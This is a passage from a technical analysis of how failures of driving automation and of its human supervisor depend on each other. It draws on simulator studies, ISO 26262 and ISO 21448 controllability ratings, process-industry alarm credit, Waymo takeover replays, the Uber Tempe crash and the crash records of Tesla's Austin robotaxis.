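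These figures could serve directly as branch probabilities in an event sequence diagram. Suppose the automation fails 100 times in a million demands and gives a warning in 90 of those cases. We would then expect 90 × 0.06 = 5.4 collisions after a warning and 10 × 0.52 = 5.2 without one, or 10.6 in total. The silent failures cause about half of the collisions, although they are a tenth of the failures. Using the supervisor's general failure probability of 0.01 on both branches would give just one collision.

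The researchers also built a Bayesian network linking the driver, the car and the surroundings to takeover performance. UC Davis calls it effective at capturing these relationships but leaves predicting collisions to future work. In July 2026, Correa-Jullian and colleagues still described building and validating the complete network as future work. The experiments are part of Correa-Jullian's dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which applies the same approach to lower-level driver assistance and to remote operators.

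Even when complete, a network based on this experiment will represent only half of the dependence between the supervisor and the automation. The automation failed in every drive by design, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so the data can't show whether heavy traffic makes it more likely to fail, or to fail silently.

Drivers rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each drive. The average was 4.96 after drives with a warning in light traffic and 3.89 after drives without a warning, whether traffic was light or heavy. Collisions were also more common without a warning. Because the ratings came after the failure, a failure without a warning probably lowered trust. An analyst whose network treated trust as a cause of collisions might instead conclude that distrustful drivers crash more. To test whether trust affects takeovers, researchers would need ratings from before the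 failure.

Self-reported confidence is no better as a model input. Before the test, 90% of participants agreed at least slightly that they trusted their ability to resume control.

Research on autonomous ships has produced a network that is closer to completion. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues had people take over a simulated ferry from a control center on shore and built a Bayesian network from the results. Available time affected performance most, followed by task complexity and whether there was an advance warning. Experience had no significant effect. Boredom mattered only in combination with available time, an interaction that a method with one fixed weight per factor, like SLIM, cannot represent. Cheng and colleagues also separate failures that the ship detects from silent ones. A network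 for cars should do the same, though shore operators' error rates wouldn't apply to drivers, who may have only seconds to respond.

### Where the numbers come from

| Model | Source of the numbers | What can link the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Kantarci, fault tree and network | Target failure rates | Nothing, since the tree covers vehicle subsystems |
| Cosmin-Spanoche, heavy trucks | None, since the output is a list of metrics | Tasks in which the driver relies on the automation |
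| Werling and colleagues, traffic-jam system | Customers' cars and test tracks | Shared conditions, but only between vehicle functions |
| Liao and colleagues, Level 3 takeover | Expert opinion and empirical data | The conditions of the chosen scene |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues, tailgating | Driving simulator | Warnings and traffic, as set by the researchers |
| Cheng and colleagues, ferry | Ship simulator | Available time, task complexity and warnings |

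No published model appears to have used data from vehicles on the road to estimate the dependence between the automation and its supervisor. Werling and colleagues have road data for the automation, and the UCLA researchers have simulator data for the driver. An analyst could combine these data only if both sets described the same conditions. A simulator's "heavy traffic" may be very different from the traffic in which a particular car's software performs poorly.

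### Can a joint activity be split into separate errors?

A more basic objection is that the driver and the automation drive a supervised car together, so a model that lists each one's errors separately will miss failures that arise from their interaction. Suppose a car begins to slow for a cyclist. The driver takes this as a sign that the car has detected the cyclist and rests a foot on the brake to be ready. The light pressure switches the automation off. The car stops slowing and hits the cyclist while the driver is still waiting for it to brake. The software worked as designed and the driver was paying attention, so it is hard to classify the crash as either "automation fails" or "supervisor fails".

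Zahmat Doost and Gorman, in *Enhancing Human-Autonomous System Interaction and Team Dynamics in Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, argue that traditional frameworks don't fully account for this kind of coordination, and that poor coordination can cause critical safety failures. As a practical alternative, *A system safety assurance framework* adds a model of the safety driver's beliefs about the vehicle to a hazard analysis of a Level 4 prototype, then uses the results to create test scenarios in which the driver and vehicle might interact unsafely. This method could well uncover the brake-pedal problem, but it wouldn't measure how often it occurs.

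Modelers have responded by including the team itself in the model. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) apply performance shaping factors to the automation as well as to the person. A person's attention corresponds to how the computer allocates its resources, and a person's bias to flaws in the training data or algorithms. They add factors that belong to the pair, such as communication, role awareness and coordination. They argue that internal and external conditions influence the observable behavior of both people and software, even though the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Their paper is about remote operators, but they present the approach as applying to human-automation teams in general.

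The reply gives the dependence a place in the model, since poor coordination could be a parent of both failures in a Bayesian network, but it doesn't supply a value. Using the same names for people and machines is also risky. Joe (2014) warns that popular ideas about teamwork do not always transfer to teams of people and automation. For example, a driver's bias and a bias in the training data have different origins, so an analyst who merged them into one parent called "bias" would create a dependence that doesn't exist.

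The objection is strongest against models that predict the pair's performance from separate estimates for each member, and weaker against a measured P(S | A). A count of the automation failures that end in a collision includes the effects of misunderstandings and clumsy handovers, whether or not anyone can attribute them to the driver or the car. The count would still not include the cyclist's case if the automation would have stopped in time, because that accident belongs to the separate term for harmful interventions. The measured value may also go out of date after any update, such as a change to how the brake pedal switches the automation off, and getting a new one requires a model of the interaction or another experiment.

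## What credit do safety standards allow for the driver?

Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety analysis attributes to the supervisor. A carmaker that claims credit has to follow safety standards, which restrict what its engineers may assume about drivers. The main standard for production cars is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

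### Controllability in ISO 26262

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event, meaning a malfunction in a particular driving situation, on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how common the driving situation is. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how likely the driver or anyone else involved is to prevent the harm. A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

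ISO 26262 credits the driver through the controllability class. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's description of drivers in class C2 as "usually able to avoid harm".

| Class | Drivers who can avoid harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

Becker, Yount and colleagues applied this scheme for the US road-safety agency in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018). In one example, the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. They rated this S3, because the car could hit a rigid obstacle, and E4, because cars spend more than 10% of their time in such driving. If the driver of a Level 2 car isn't paying attention, the class is C3 and the integrity level is D. If at least 99% of drivers could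 steer back in time, the class would be C1 and the integrity level B.

Across all driving situations, Becker and colleagues rated this hazard B for Level 2 cars designed to keep the driver engaged and D for those that are not. A carmaker that can show its driver monitoring works could therefore develop its lane centering to a much less demanding level. But they rated excessive steering by the system D even with an engaged driver, so a carmaker cannot take credit for driver attention in every kind of failure.

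Dependence can change the class. In the running example, the supervisor fails on 1% of all demands, which is C1. In the version with ordinary and hard demands, the same supervisor fails on 45.6% of the automation's failures, which is C3. An analyst who overlooked the dependence would rate the automation B instead of D. With P(S) at 0.01, C2 requires a degree of dependence of at most about 0.09, so THERP's low level falls in C2 and its moderate level in C3.

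Even the right level may not make up for the lost protection. Moving from B to D lowers the suggested limit on dangerous random hardware failures tenfold, from one per 10 million hours to one per 100 million, but the supervisor in this example fails 46 times as often as the analyst assumed. Level D also calls for more rigorous software development, though there is no agreed way to convert that into a failure rate.

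### Which drivers, and what are they doing?

A controllability class is a judgment about typical drivers in a given situation. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, explains that experts often make this judgment by combining their knowledge of a feature with experience of how vehicles handle. Monkhouse considers this workable for an industry whose products have evolved slowly and whose controls have barely changed in a century. For example, if an engine delivers too much power, the driver can lift off the accelerator or brake. Engineers can therefore set a limit that drivers can handle, such as requiring that acceleration not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 meters per second squared for longer than one second.

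This reasoning assumes the driver is in control throughout and so knows what the car and the traffic are doing. ISO 26262 also lets engineers assume the driver is fit to drive, holds a license and obeys the law. A person supervising automation may meet all those conditions and still be slow to notice a failure.

On the motorway bend that Mole and colleagues modeled, about 99% of drivers who expected a failure would keep the car in its lane, which is on the border of C1. With the same malfunction, road and speed, fewer than 25% of surprised drivers would do so, which is well inside C3. A controllability class can therefore reflect dependence, but only if engineers assess people who have been supervising the automation and don't know that it is about to fail.

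The controllability class may also change as drivers get used to automation. Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, warn that drivers may lose the experience they need to handle a critical situation unaided, so that they could no longer control a hazard that earlier drivers could have managed.

Evidence for a controllability class is often thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) notes that ISO 26262 leaves it unclear how to build that evidence. An annex describes a test for C2 in which 20 drivers face the malfunction and all of them avoid harm. If the true success rate were 86%, 20 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the test supports a rate of roughly 85% rather than 90%. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure, and 99% would take 299. According to the annex, a test for C1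 may not be feasible, so engineers will usually have to rely on judgment for C1, even though it earns more credit than C2.

### Does the driver have to pass an independence test?

Under ISO 26262, engineers may split a safety requirement between two technical elements if either element can meet it alone, and then develop each to a lower integrity level. An ASIL D requirement, for instance, can become two ASIL B requirements. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and engineers must support this with a dependent failure analysis, in which they look for causes that could disable both elements and ways one element's failure could cause the other to fail.

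A driver rated C1 can also reduce the automation's requirement from D to B, as much as a second B element would, but engineers don't have to do a dependent failure analysis of the driver and the automation. The driver isn't an element of the system under analysis, and engineers apply the credit earlier, when they set the level. They must still specify any driver action that their safety concept relies on, provide suitable controls and displays, and check controllability when they validate the vehicle.

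This difference is reasonable if engineers measure controllability with unsuspecting supervisors who face the malfunction in the driving situation being rated. An analyst needs an independence test when combining two failure probabilities that were estimated separately. Controllability is supposed to be conditional on the malfunction, so this experiment estimates P(S | A) for the hazardous event directly, and the analyst doesn't need to establish independence. A rating based on manual driving or experts' intuition provides neither a conditional probability nor evidence of independence.

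### Credit that is already built into the car

Much of the credit for drivers is hidden in the safety ratings of ordinary components such as brakes and steering. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that engineers may have developed the brakes to a lower safety rating because a driver who lost power assistance would press the pedal harder. Drivers also cope with burst tires and headlights that fail at speed. If a developer replaces the driver with a fully autonomous system, that system has to do all of this too, or the original safety argument no longer holds.

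The developer may not have access to the carmaker's analysis and so may not know what the carmaker assumed the driver would do. Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reverse-engineering these assumptions. If neither is possible, the developer should analyze how the vehicle's components could fail, and assume that the automation must handle defects already reported in comparable production cars, such as uncommanded acceleration. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, also argue that the terminology of industry safety standards carries assumptions from vehicles that people supervise.

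The old ratings may also be wrong for a supervised car, though the problem is less obvious because the car still has a driver. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which corrects the steering when a distracted driver drifts. The rating for a sudden loss of power steering in the same car is based on an attentive driver. A driver who needs help staying in lane has probably stopped paying attention, and so may also respond slowly if the power steering fails. The same inattention can therefore make the driver fail at several tasks, each of which earned credit in a separate analysis. Engineers who add automation to a car should therefore recheck the controllability ratings of its conventional parts.

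### Other vehicle standards

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in the dark. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including drivers who stop watching the road. According to Monkhouse, the standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5 and proposes using the ISO 26262 scheme to classify risk.

Reusing the scheme creates a problem because exposure measures how common a driving situation is, not how often the automation fails in it. This works for a wire that is equally likely to break in any weather, but not for a camera that fails mostly in the dark. In the example with ordinary and hard demands, hard demands are 1% of the total. If they also take up 1% of driving time, their exposure class is E3, which with S3 and C3 gives level C. But 90% of the automation's failures occur on those demands,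 so rating exposure by share of failures would raise the class to E4 and the level to D.

An example calculation in an annex to ISO 21448 avoids this by making each probability conditional on the previous step:

accidents per hour = hazardous behaviors per hour × P(exposed | behavior) × P(not controlled | exposed) × P(harm | not controlled).

Suppose the target is one harmful accident in 100 million hours, and the three probabilities are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The automation may then behave hazardously at most once in 100,000 hours. If drivers fail to control half of the events instead of a tenth, the limit tightens to once in 500,000 hours. This formula has the same structure as P(A) × P(S | A), and both are correct only if the driver's failure probability comes from situations in which the automation misbehaves.

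A developer can't rely on the other standards to justify credit for a monitoring user, because such users are outside their scope. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on developing and validating vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, where nobody has to watch for silent failures. The third edition of UL 4600 (2023), a standard for safety cases, covers products that need no human driver to supervise them.

SAE J3018, revised in 2020, gives guidance on using safety drivers to test prototypes on public roads, including how to select, train and oversee the drivers. Following it should lower a safety driver's failure probability, but the standard doesn't give a value for that probability to use in a fault tree. A developer who needs one has to make a separate argument, such as the road-testing safety case that Koopman and Osyk proposed.

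### Alarm response in the process industry

Engineers at chemical plants have long faced a similar question about operators who respond to alarms. They often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates accident rates to the nearest power of ten. An analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a failed controller, by the failure probability of each protection layer. If a controller fails once in 10 years, the operator misses one alarm in 10 and a relief valve fails once in 100 demands, an accident should occur about once in 10,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if each layer is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.

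The usual limit on the operator's credit is a tenfold reduction in risk, which means a failure probability of 0.1. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's safety regulator, gives 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best that may be achievable with exceptional care. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, expect about 0.05 under the best conditions, a figure analysts would normally round up to 0.1.

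The limit of 0.1 is also a regulatory threshold. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and its operator count as a low-integrity function if they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A company may claim a larger factor, but the whole function, from the sensor to the operator's action, then becomes a safety instrumented system under the standard BS EN 61511 and has to meet stricter requirements. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of 100.

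Bridges and Clark apply the independence requirement strictly when a person causes the initiating event. Nobody in that person's workgroup, including supervisors, can then count as a protection layer, because colleagues trust each other too much to catch mistakes reliably. Even maintenance and operations staff usually trust each other too much to count as separate groups. Exceptions are possible if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if the missed alarm keeps repeating. The operator must also be able to detect, diagnose, decide and act in the time available. If a plant uses drills as evidence, each operator must complete one about once a year.

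Applying these rules to a car would be stricter than controllability ratings based on manual driving. A silent failure raises no alarm, so the driver would get no credit for it. A warning from the automation that has just failed might not count either, because it isn't independent of the initiating event. Suppose a separate monitor gives warning of 90% of the automation's failures. With a failure probability of 0.1 after a warning and 1 after silence,

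P(S | A) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

That would mean 19 accidents per million demands in the running example. The collision rates from the UCLA tailgating study gave 10.6 for the same mix of warnings and silent failures, so the process-industry rule is more conservative here, by a factor of nearly two. The rule could still give the driver too much credit for failures that leave only a second or two to respond.

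### Evidence-based credit, a cap or none

Some engineers would give the driver no credit. Becker and colleagues use C3 for all Level 4 and 5 vehicles, some of which may not have a steering wheel. Martin and colleagues say that highly automated functions may also need C3, because the driver doesn't have to monitor the road. These are easy cases, since the design doesn't depend on anyone watching. The case for denying credit to a supervisor needs other evidence, such as the reports Becker and colleagues cite of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, and research suggesting that a driver's attention can take about 10 seconds to return to the road. Bridges and Clark report that some companies in the process industry refuse credit partly because human error rates are so hard to estimate and measure.

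Giving no credit is safe as long as developers then make the automation good enough on its own, but it ignores the protection a supervisor provides. In the example with ordinary and hard demands, removing the supervisor would raise accidents from 46 to 100 per million demands. A developer who gets no credit for supervisors also has less reason to spend money on training or monitoring them.

A cap, as in HSE's guidance, gives some credit but prevents an analyst from claiming that a person is extremely reliable. It also limits the error if the analyst has overlooked some dependence. With a cap of 0.1, the running example has one accident per million miles instead of one per 10 million. But a cap can't replace an estimate of dependence. The supervisor in the example with hard demands fails on 45.6% of the automation's failures, so an analyst who entered 0.1 would still understate the risk by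 a factor of more than four. Logerot raises a similar doubt about process plants in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asking whether companies do enough to ensure that operators succeed 90% of the time.

In *Three laws good*, Cook, Simpson and colleagues, who work on ships at BAE Systems, object to how designers respond to such limits. Because analysts don't credit operators with a failure probability below 0.01 in urgent, safety-critical tasks, designers put their effort into the automation and leave people with the situations it can't handle. In one of their illustrations, the automation runs a system 90% of the time and fails 1% of that time, while people handle the difficult remaining 10% and fail 10% of it. Overall, the automation contributes a failure rate of 0.9% and people contribute 1%, so more than half of the failures come from a tenth of the operation.

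This is a good reason to design for the operator, but a weaker reason to raise the cap in cars. Under a cap of 0.1, a developer who reduces a supervisor's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.1 gets full credit. The cap removes the incentive only for improvements beyond 0.1, and many drivers in the experiments did worse than that after silent failures.

The third position is to give as much credit as the evidence supports. ISO 26262 takes this approach in principle, although its C1 ratings are hard to test. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, describe a Dow Chemical method in which safety teams use human reliability assessment to check whether an operator's response deserves credit. Bridges and Clark accept measured performance, expert judgment or calculation as evidence if the plant documents and audits it.

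Monkhouse also wants to keep controllability for Levels 1 to 4, but argues that it needs a new definition because the driver and the automation now share the task of keeping the car safe. In Monkhouse's method, engineers list what the driver and the automation must each do, look for hazards that come from sharing control, and argue in the safety case that they have dealt with those hazards. The method is still a proof of concept and doesn't produce a failure probability, but it could identify the situations where engineers need to measure one.

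Evidence-based credit makes the best use of a good supervisor, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because a favorable test can justify a large reduction in risk. A plant can drill its operators every year, as a test fleet can its safety drivers. Carmakers can't require their customers to face surprise failures on a test track, so for users who supervise the automation, they have to rely on experiments with other people or on road records.

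## Can the dependence be measured from test fleets and crash records?

A fleet operator that wants credit based on road records has to show how often its supervisors failed on the demands where the automation failed. Call it a rescue when the supervisor prevents the accident after an automation failure, and a miss when the accident happens anyway. With R rescues and M misses,

P(S | A) = M / (M + R),

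which is the ratio Yang and Park used for pairs of human errors.

Road records contain neither number directly. Fleets log takeovers, also called disengagements, but most takeovers are not rescues. Crash reports omit every rescue, because no crash occurred, and they mix the misses with crashes that neither the automation nor the supervisor could have prevented, such as a rear-end collision while stopped at a red light.

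Supervisors often can't tell whether a takeover was needed. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users describe taking over before a maneuver because they felt uncomfortable or distrusted the car. One said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." According to *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), studies of safety drivers' takeovers often focus on how often they happen, which conditions contribute to them and what failed technically. Such studies help estimate how often the automation fails, but not how often the supervisor misses a failure.

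National crash data also omit rescues, so they give no value for R. They do include candidates for M. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them, a light vehicle with a safety driver aboard hit something ahead while the automation was engaged. In another 10, the driver had deliberately switched the automation off shortly before a similar impact. All 31 are candidates for M, although the driver may have caused some of the last 10.

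### Replaying takeovers in simulation

To find the rescues, engineers can simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat. For each takeover, they gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings, and simulated the next few seconds of driving. They used the software version running at the time, since a later one might have learned from the same event.

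They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user. If it did, they ran another simulation that modeled how the other person would have braked or swerved. For example, suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If a simulation omits the takeover but keeps that driver's recorded path, the driver hits the slowing car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

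The replays produced 29 simulated contacts. Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to one, so the operators must have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. An analyst who counted every takeover as a rescue would overestimate R by a factor of about a thousand.

M is also uncertain. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts, at least one of which occurred during a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Treating all 18 as misses gives a P(S | A) of 18/47, or 0.38. But in 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the operator could probably have done little about it. If the other four were all misses, the estimate is 4/33, or 0.12, and if none were, it is zero. The estimate depends heavily on which contacts are judged to be misses, and a crash report may not contain enough detail to decide.

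Replay also adds assumptions about how other drivers react. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a simpler simulation, in which the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. If engineers replayed takeovers that way, other drivers would never brake to avoid a collision, so too many takeovers would count as rescues and the estimate of P(S | A) would be too low. If the simulated drivers reacted too skillfully, the estimate would be too high.

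Small labeling errors in the replay matter because rescues are a tiny share of takeovers. If the replay wrongly labels one needless takeover in a thousand as necessary, 29,000 takeovers yield 29 false rescues. That would double R in Waymo's data and roughly halve the estimate of P(S | A).

One remedy is to estimate the probability that each takeover was necessary and add these probabilities to estimate R. If 30% of simulations without the takeover end in contact when other drivers' reaction times are varied, the takeover counts as 0.3 of a rescue. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic outcomes, but used a single fixed response for each situation because it was simpler and more transparent.

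### How many rescues are enough?

Suppose that a replay is accurate and the record contains no misses. If the supervisor misses each automation failure with probability p, the chance of n rescues in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The record excludes p with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The table applies this to THERP's dependence levels in the running example, where the automation fails once every 100,000 miles. It also gives the number of automation failures needed if the supervisor misses one of them.

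| P(S \| A) to exclude | Failures needed, no misses | Failures needed, one miss | Miles needed, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 (high dependence) | 5 | 8 | 0.5 million |
| 0.151 (moderate) | 19 | 30 | 1.9 million |
| 0.0595 (low) | 49 | 78 | 4.9 million |
| 0.01 (zero) | 299 | 473 | 29.9 million |

A modest fleet can therefore rule out high dependence quickly, but showing that the supervisor is as good as the independence product assumes takes tens of millions of miles. Waymo's 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles are about one every 210,000 miles. At that rate, observing 49 rescues would take 10 million miles, and observing 299 would take 63 million. Software that fails less often needs more miles, and developers may release many new versions during that time.

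Good supervisors can also fail these tests. A supervisor whose true conditional failure probability is 0.01 has a 61% chance of making 49 rescues in a row, but only a 5% chance of making 299. To have an even chance of reaching 299, a supervisor must miss no more than about 1 failure in 430. A developer should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum, and should fix its size in advance rather than stop at the first favorable result.

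### What pooling hides

Developers can reach these numbers faster by pooling data across software versions, drivers and routes, but the pooled rate may not be accurate for any of them. Suppose an early version fails 900 times and the supervisors miss 9 of those failures, or 1%. A later version fails 100 times and they miss 20, or 20%. The pooled rate is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%, which is close to the early version's rate because that version supplied most of the failures. Customers will drive the later version, whose supervisors miss failures at about seven times the pooled rate.

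Pooling drivers causes a different problem, because the sample-size calculation assumes that each automation failure is an independent trial, but a careless driver may miss many in a row. If nine of ten drivers catch every failure and the tenth catches none, the average miss rate is 10%. If 49 failures were spread randomly over all ten drivers, the chance of seeing no misses would be about 0.6%. If all 49 happened to five drivers picked at random, that chance would be 50%, the chance that the careless driver wasn't picked. A developer with a clean record therefore has to report the number of drivers as well as the number of rescues.

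Pooling data across routes can hide dependence, just as pooling across software versions can. If most failures occur on a familiar loop where operators know what to expect, the pooled rate will be too low for a new city. Splitting the data avoids this but requires many more rescues. Four software versions, three kinds of route, and day and night make 24 groups, and 49 rescues in each would total 1,176.

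Models of dependent sensor errors partly solve this problem. When a camera, a lidar and a radar cover the same road, each produces an output for every object in view, so engineers can use the others' detections to find one sensor's misses and check whether they cluster in rain or at long range. The shared conditions in the network that Werling and colleagues built for BMW's traffic-jam system are based on this idea. Misses by a single sensor are common enough to count, and the model uses them to estimate how often several sensors will miss together, which is much rarer.

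A supervisor produces no output to analyze while the car is driving well, but an inward-facing camera can record where they are looking on every mile. A developer could use these recordings to estimate how often supervisors look away in each class of conditions, then weight those rates by how often the automation fails in each class. This would provide far more data than waiting for supervisors to miss failures. However, it would measure only whether supervisors are watching, which is the first step of their task, and would leave out any dependence within a class.

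### How both channels failed in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), has unusually complete data on both channels because the vehicle logged what its software computed and a camera filmed the operator.

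| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts a path clear of the car | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the lane and plans a path around it | Looking down |
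| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if that would only soften the impact. The operator was expected to act during that one-second delay, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

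The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, according to the NTSB, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

The evidence is against darkness as a common cause. Streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough for a driver to see her, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator looked down before the software had detected anything, so the automation's failure did not cause her to look away. That failure did remove a chance to recover, because the alert came too late for anyone to use.

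NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and named several contributing failures at Uber, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Many of the company's decisions weakened both channels or made one rely on the other:

- Uber's test division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so risk assessment was weak for both the software and its supervision.
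- Operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this, but it didn't give the software the same ability. It relied on the operator to cover a known weakness.
- About five months before the crash, Uber stopped sending a second person in each car. The remaining operator had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road.
- Supervisors at Uber rarely reviewed the videos of operators, even though earlier checks had caught 18 of them breaking the company's phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.
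- Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

An analyst could represent these decisions as a shared cause beneath both inputs to the AND gate, but the crash does not show how strong the resulting dependence was. P(S) was very high for this operator, and a person who looks away a third of the time will sometimes do so during an automation failure by chance alone. The two failures could therefore have coincided without any dependence.

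Uber's earlier record wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a pedestrian vandalized it. In one, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the last, the car struck a bent bollard, and this is the only one that looks like a miss. Counting the Tempe crash, M is 2. P(S | A) would be 0.17 if operators had made 10 rescues and 0.01 if they had made 198.

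### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

In June 2025, Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen automated cars, each carrying a safety monitor (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). By early 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those crashes to get one every 57,000 miles. The cars had monitors aboard for most of those miles.

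The figure is for the whole system of software, monitors and remote operators. To find the monitors' contribution, we first need to know what happened in each crash. Tesla initially withheld its crash descriptions but later released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces all the descriptions up to March 2026. A monitor was present in each of these crashes.

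| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| A tire punctured on uneven pavement, and the car then touched a curb | 1 |

The five objects were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck, and the cars hit them at 1 to 18 mph. These collisions are the clearest misses, and all five happened by the end of January. That is about one miss every 160,000 miles, compared with one crash every 57,000 miles. The misses may not reflect inattention, because a monitor without a steering wheel within reach could at best stop the car.

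The number of rescues is unknown. The same five misses in 800,000 miles are consistent with very different monitors and very different software:

| Rescues | P(S \| A) | Miles per automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 80,000 |
| 79 | 0.0595 | 9,500 |
| 495 | 0.01 | 1,600 |

In the first row, the software is fairly reliable and the monitors catch half of its failures. In the last row, the software fails 50 times as often and the monitors catch nearly all of its failures. Both rows have the same crash record, so only a count of necessary interventions could distinguish them.

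Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult. Gioino cites a Tesla figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers and an NHTSA-based estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. At those rates, a human driver would have 3.5 or 1.6 crashes over 800,000 miles, compared with the robotaxis' 14. But the 14 include a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car, which a private driver might never report. A fair comparison would use contacts of the same severity on the same streets. It would show how many of these crashes to expect for any car in central Austin, and so how many might be due to the automation and its monitors, but it wouldn't give the number of rescues.

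*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) has the latest tally, which runs through September 2026 and counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. Tesla began removing monitors on January 22, and its driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. The totals are no longer for Austin alone, since The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September crash in Dallas. They may also rise, because many of Tesla's earlier crash reports arrived months late, which led NHTSA to open an audit in October 2025 (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

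With both supervised and driverless miles, there is in principle another way to estimate the conditional failure probability. If the software, roads and reporting are the same, and monitors cause no crashes themselves,

P(S | A) = accidents per mile with a supervisor / accidents per mile without one.

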